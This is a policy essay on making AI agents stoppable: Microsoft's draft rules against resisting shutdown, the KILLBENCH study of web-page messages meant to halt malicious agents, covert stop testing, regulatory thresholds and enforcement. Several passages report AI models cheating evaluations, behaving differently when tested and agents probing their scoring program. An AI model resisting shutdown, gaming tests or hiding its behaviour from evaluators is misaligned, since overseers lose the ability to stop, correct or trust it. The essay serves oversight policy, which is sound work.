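Microsoft intends to train its own models this way. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, would require the models to let people interrupt, shut down or correct them at any time. They must not resist or evade a shutdown, or widen their own task, according to *微软开始强调“人类控制权* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning, Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry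 weighs slowdown*.

Microsoft counts any breach of its AI control code of conduct as a failure. It allowed six weeks for public comment and planned to use the code in training after that, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软公布AI控制行为准则* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, so it is too early to judge its effect.

The rule against widening a task may prevent more harm than the rule on shutdown, because it applies before anyone has noticed a problem. The models may still break either rule, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sensibly has the company assess whether a model could undermine human control to the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

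Training can also make an agent too obedient, like the one that took orders from a stranger who used its owner's name. Microsoft's rule would be safer if the agent program checked who sent a command before passing it to the model.

### Agents whose operators will not cooperate

Trained obedience and a stop interface both depend on an operator who wants to be able to stop the agent. Someone who uses an agent to collect personal data from websites can run an open-weight model on a home computer, choose a version without safety training, and leave out the stop interface. The owner of a website the agent visits may control only what the agent reads there.

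Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could halt a malicious agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data, and 250 harmless tasks for comparison. On the second page each agent visited, they placed one of four kinds of message, such as a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws. They recorded whether the agent halted at once, halted partway through or carried on to the end. The agents included one whose instructions prepared it to ignore such messages and one built on a model without safety training.

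Some agents refused the harmful request before they saw any message, so the main score leaves those runs out. If 40 of 100 agents refuse on their own and the message immediately halts 30 of the other 60, the score is 50%. It would be 30% if all 100 runs counted.

None of the four messages halted agents reliably, and success depended heavily on the model. All four also stopped harmless agents, so a shop that put one on its website could turn away its customers' agents. Real-world results would probably be worse, because the test ensured that every agent that reached the second page read the message. Lee and colleagues offer the benchmark as a way to measure the problem and don't claim to have solved it.

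A law that requires a stop interface can't be enforced against these operators unless somebody can find them. In the meantime, other firms have to close the operators' accounts, block their connections and revoke any credentials they have stolen, as Hugging Face did in July. Many of these measures would also work on an agent that disobeys a cooperative owner, which is another reason to require them.

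### Evidence that would justify relying on obedience

The best evidence of whether agents obey stop commands would come from testing them during their normal work. A company could send the commands at random moments, with no sign of a test, and keep an external stop ready in case an agent carried on. Some commands should arrive when stopping would most disrupt the task, such as just before the last step of a long job.

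If agents obeyed a stop command in all of 30,000 independent trials, the company could be about 95% confident that they disobey less than once in 10,000 times (3 ÷ 30,000 = 0.0001). That would match the strictest level in IEC 61508. But 30,000 similar jobs given to copies of one model are not really independent, because a single unfamiliar situation might cause every copy to disobey. The company would therefore learn more from testing a wide range of situations than from running a large number of trials. Conitzer warns that training can produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but doesn't pursue it in situations its developers haven't evaluated.

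The company should also compare these results with those of announced tests. According to Perez, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. If agents obeyed 99.99% of commands in announced tests but only 99% at work, the announced tests would overstate how reliably agents obey at work.

If the two rates matched across several generations of models, and stayed the same after updates and on unfamiliar tasks, regulators could reasonably let providers rely on obedience for controlled stops. They should still require a control outside the agent for emergencies, because an attacker who takes over an agent can replace its well-trained model with another.

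## Could the requirement be tested and enforced?

Before a regulator could test anything, the law would have to define which agents it covers. Suppose a five-person software firm sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent is built on another company's model and can pay up to $20,000 a day without approval. Whether the law covers this agent depends almost entirely on what the law's threshold measures.

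The AI Kill Switch Act bases coverage on revenue as well as computing costs. The rival FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) uses computing power and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball uses reach, with a threshold of at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. The EU's AI Act bases coverage mainly on how a system is used, and its high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A law could also base coverage on an agent's permissions and include, for example, any agent that can spend more than $1,000 a day without a person's approval.

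| What the threshold counts | Is the payment agent covered? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | No | A small firm's agent can have access to a lot of money |
| Computing power | No, though its model may be | It ignores what the agent is connected to |
| Reach | No | One user can run thousands of agents |
| Use | No, unless it also assesses people's credit | It misses risky access in routine office work |
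| Permissions | Yes | Permissions change, and a business can divide them between agents |

A regulator can apply a computing threshold before a model has earned anything, but the threshold may miss a firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model, since that firm may have trained nothing itself. Ball's threshold counts the people who start sessions, so a shop owner who leaves a hundred agents running counts once. The EU's list would cover an agent that scores customers' credit but never moves money, and would miss one that could empty the shop's bank account. That scope suits a law concerned with people's rights better than a rule about stopping agents.

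A threshold based on permissions matches the danger best. It would have to count all the agents that can use an account, or the shop could replace its agent with 25 others that can each spend $800 a day. It would also cover many small businesses, which is reasonable only if the basic test is cheap and mostly automatic.

### What a test would measure

Testers could run the payment agent on realistic work, stop it 200 times at random moments and record five things. The results here are hypothetical.

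| Measure | How testers would obtain it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the command to the agent's last new action | Usually 6 seconds, at worst 95 |
| Sub-agents reached | Compare those that halted with the testers' own full list | 98.5% |
| Late actions | Count payments at the bank | 31 completed after the command, including 4 that started after it |
| State preserved | Compare the agent's list of open payments with the bank's | 3 payments missing from the agent's list |
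| Behaviour when something fails | Cut the network or shut down the stop service in 20 further trials | Reached its safe state in 19 |

A legal limit should apply to even the slowest runs, or at least to 99 in every 100, because a stop that typically takes six seconds can sometimes take 95. Testers should also count the 27 late payments that were already on their way, which the stop couldn't recall, separately from the four new ones, which show that the stop failed. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, warns that the log can show a clean shutdown of the main agent while its sub-agents' calls go on to finish.

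The failure trials should include a lost connection before the stop command arrives, a lost connection before the agent can acknowledge it, and an outage of the service that renews the agent's permissions. Testers should also restart the agent's server after a stop. The agent should stay stopped until somebody resets it, as a machine does after an emergency stop. Many servers restart programs automatically, so agents could commonly fail this test.

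The results are also useful in an emergency. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) recommends writing the expected stopping time next to the instruction for using the switch. Otherwise, staff might keep waiting for a stop that has already failed. In its example, a stop should take 45 seconds, and if the agent is still active after 60 seconds, staff should move to a code change that takes about eight minutes. If the agent does $1 of damage a second, the damage is $45 when the stop works as expected and about $540 when staff need the code change.

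### How often to repeat it

A stop control can break without anyone noticing. In a second article, Kelly points out that most other controls run constantly, so their faults soon show up, while a kill switch plays no part in normal operation.

Suppose a fault disables the control about once every two years, and people discover it only at the next drill. With quarterly drills, the fault lasts 1.5 months on average, so the control is out of order about 6% of the time (1.5 months ÷ 24 months). Monthly drills reduce this to about 2%, and weekly drills to about 0.5%. Under IEC 61508, quarterly or monthly drills would meet only the lowest safety integrity level, and weekly drills would meet the next one.

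Software faults, however, mostly come with changes rather than at random. For example, someone might add a new tool without registering its credential with the stop service. Running an automatic test after every change to the model, tools, credentials or agent program would therefore find more faults than running the same number of tests at fixed intervals. A weekly test would still be worthwhile, because a provider might update the model without telling the shop. Drills in which a person has to notice the problem and find the control could be less frequent, perhaps twice a year.

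MuleSoft advises customers to rehearse a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't in live use. This is a safe start, but a practice agent usually has practice credentials, so the rehearsal won't reveal a live credential that everyone has forgotten. Some drills therefore have to stop the real agent, at a quiet time.

### Cheating on the test

A company could cheat on a stop test, for instance by giving the testers' account a faster connection to the stop service. Volkswagen cheated on laboratory emissions tests in much the same way, with software that ran its diesel cars' full pollution controls only when it detected a test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. Regulators could make cheating on stop tests harder by buying the product anonymously and by stopping some agents while they work for customers who have agreed to it.

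Models often suspect that they are being tested, and they might behave differently in a test even if no one at the company intended it. Perez cites the investigators of July's break-in at Hugging Face, who concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scoring program worked. Such differences matter mainly for stops that rely on the agent's cooperation. Testers should report the results for those stops separately, because a reliable external control could otherwise hide an agent's failure to cooperate.

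### What outsiders can see now

Buyers can't yet compare how well different agents stop. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety-related subjects, including sandboxing, safety evaluations and known incidents, for each of 30 widely used agents. As of the end of 2025, they found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

The index records stopping separately from those eight subjects, and companies disclose more about it. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously without one: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A shop using such a platform might have to shut down the agent that answers its customers to stop the one paying invoices.

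Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no tests, so they may have recorded stops that don't work and missed others that exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They found documented testing by outsiders for only three of the agents.

In June 2026, the AI Agent Index website still listed the 2025 edition as current, although many of the products had changed since the data were collected. A law requiring companies to publish stop-test results in a common format would give buyers more up-to-date information, at little cost to companies that already run the tests.

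### The unfinished European standard

The EU's stop-button clause is short, and a harmonised standard is supposed to supply the engineering detail. CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations writing the AI Act's standards, have published the first of them, EN 18286, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission gave it legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have, so a company can follow it without having a stop that works.

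A separate standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers stopping, but it is still a draft. The German edition came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's national standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

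The contents list DIN has published is encouraging. The draft has clauses on how quickly people must be able to react, what to do when they can't intervene in real time, and which measures a provider may leave to the deployer. It also has a clause of only about a page on the transition to a safe state. The headings include testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, but not testing the stop.

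CEN and CENELEC have a temporary fast track for AI standards that skips the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the oversight draft takes this route, a good suggestion for a stop test could be left out of the first edition.

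Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules could start earlier if the standards and other guidance were ready, and on the current dates at the latest. The final law fixes the dates, so the stop-button duty for sensitive uses begins on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standard is finished. Without the standard, each provider would have to work out for itself what a halt in a safe state requires.

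### Agents that are hard to reach

With an open-weight model, the code around it is often public too. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have an open-source framework or agent program, so a user with some skill could delete the stop control from those agents. A law could require publishers to ship the control switched on and make any business that removes it responsible for the consequences. It could also place duties on the websites that distribute models, though no law in Perez's survey covers those sites. The closest precedent he describes is a Chinese rule that requires app stores to reject or remove apps that break the rules on human-like AI. Removing a model from a website would prevent new downloads but wouldn't affect existing copies.

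Self-hosted agents are easier to regulate when a business runs them. If a shop kept its payment agent on a computer in the back office, an inspector could ask for a demonstration of the emergency stop. Inspectors can't visit every hobbyist's home, but a private agent that moves money needs a bank. The bank could refuse to issue a payment credential for the agent unless its owner provided proof of a recent stop test, and could revoke the credential in an emergency.

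This works only if the bank can tell an agent from a person. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents identify themselves in ways that resemble ordinary human browsing, and only seven publish stable details that a website can check. An owner could also share their own password with the agent. People would avoid the agent credential unless banks made it more convenient than the owner's login.

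Most agents would be foreign products for most regulators. Of the 30 in the index, 21 come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies in China. The EU has some leverage over foreign providers that want to sell there, but little over someone who offers a free download. Perez reports that under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical and other necessary measures" against services based abroad, which could include blocking them. A block might keep local users away from a foreign agent, but the agent would still run and could reach local businesses from servers elsewhere.

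Divided responsibility may be the most common difficulty. The AI Agent Index notes that a developer often controls only some of an agent's parts, and that testing the model alone is not enough because the risks depend on the agent's tools and autonomy. Monique Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, expects the stop functions to be part of the models, with other companies' systems building on them. A stop function in the model would leave the payment agent's bank credential working.

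Whoever makes a change could be required to test the stop. The software firm would test it on a standard installation and again whenever it updated the agent. If the shop switched banks, it would have to check that a stop blocked payments at the new one. To do this well, the shop would need to know what the firm had tested. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to document their testing and show regulators the records on request, and Perez proposes giving deployers access as well.

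### Ways to enforce it

Assessment before sale would catch products that have no stop control. Perez notes that under the AI Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must include an assessment of its oversight measures, and that persistent failure to produce the documentation can lead to a ban or recall. A regulator could therefore act without first proving that a stop doesn't work. But an agent may have a new model and several new tools within months of its assessment, so a regulator can infer little from the approval about the product a year later.

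Auditors can keep up with those changes if they have access and their findings have consequences. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 with up to five independent organisations that check AI models against standards for reducing risk. Perez notes that participation is voluntary. Courts may consider the results in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but the state can't use them in its own enforcement, so an audit couldn't support a state order to fix a broken emergency stop.

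Penalties deter only if offenders have a fair chance of getting caught. Suppose a company saves $100,000 a year by skipping its drills and risks a $1 million fine. If regulators catch one offender in twenty each year, the expected fine is $50,000, so the company still profits by skipping the drills. Random inspections that caught one in five would raise the expected fine to $200,000. Very large fines, such as the Kill Switch Act's $2 million a day, add little deterrence for the five-person firm, which would go bankrupt long before it had paid.

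Liability lawsuits don't depend on inspections, but the injured party has to show who caused the harm. Bhargava says showing this is very complicated for AI because courts have to consider how the model, the data and the company's governance interacted. She adds that some states won't accept the defence that the AI did it. A stop with a tested deadline would simplify part of the question. Suppose the payment agent sends 35 fraudulent payments before the shop's stop command, five within the promised 30 seconds after it and ten later. The last ten are clear evidence that the stop failed, and whoever was responsible for that part of the system should pay for them. Responsibility for the first 35 would still depend on who set the agent's permissions and who should have been watching it. The contract could settle who is responsible for the other five.

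Buyers could start enforcing the requirement immediately, because they don't need a new law to demand a stop test in a contract. Bhargava says that large companies don't always know when a vendor switches on AI functions in software they already use, so a contract should also require notice of such changes. A small shop can't negotiate these terms, but it may benefit when a government department or a large retailer does, since vendors often sell everyone the same product. Contract terms would do little for agents that no large organisation buys.

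Insurers could reach some of those smaller businesses, perhaps by charging the shop less if it had a recent drill record and a lower daily payment limit. To set a fair price, an insurer would need to know how often agents cause losses and how much a working stop reduces them, but there is little data on either. A single faulty model update could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Until insurers can estimate that risk, they will probably cap or exclude such losses, so a shop that has run every drill might still have to bear the largest ones.
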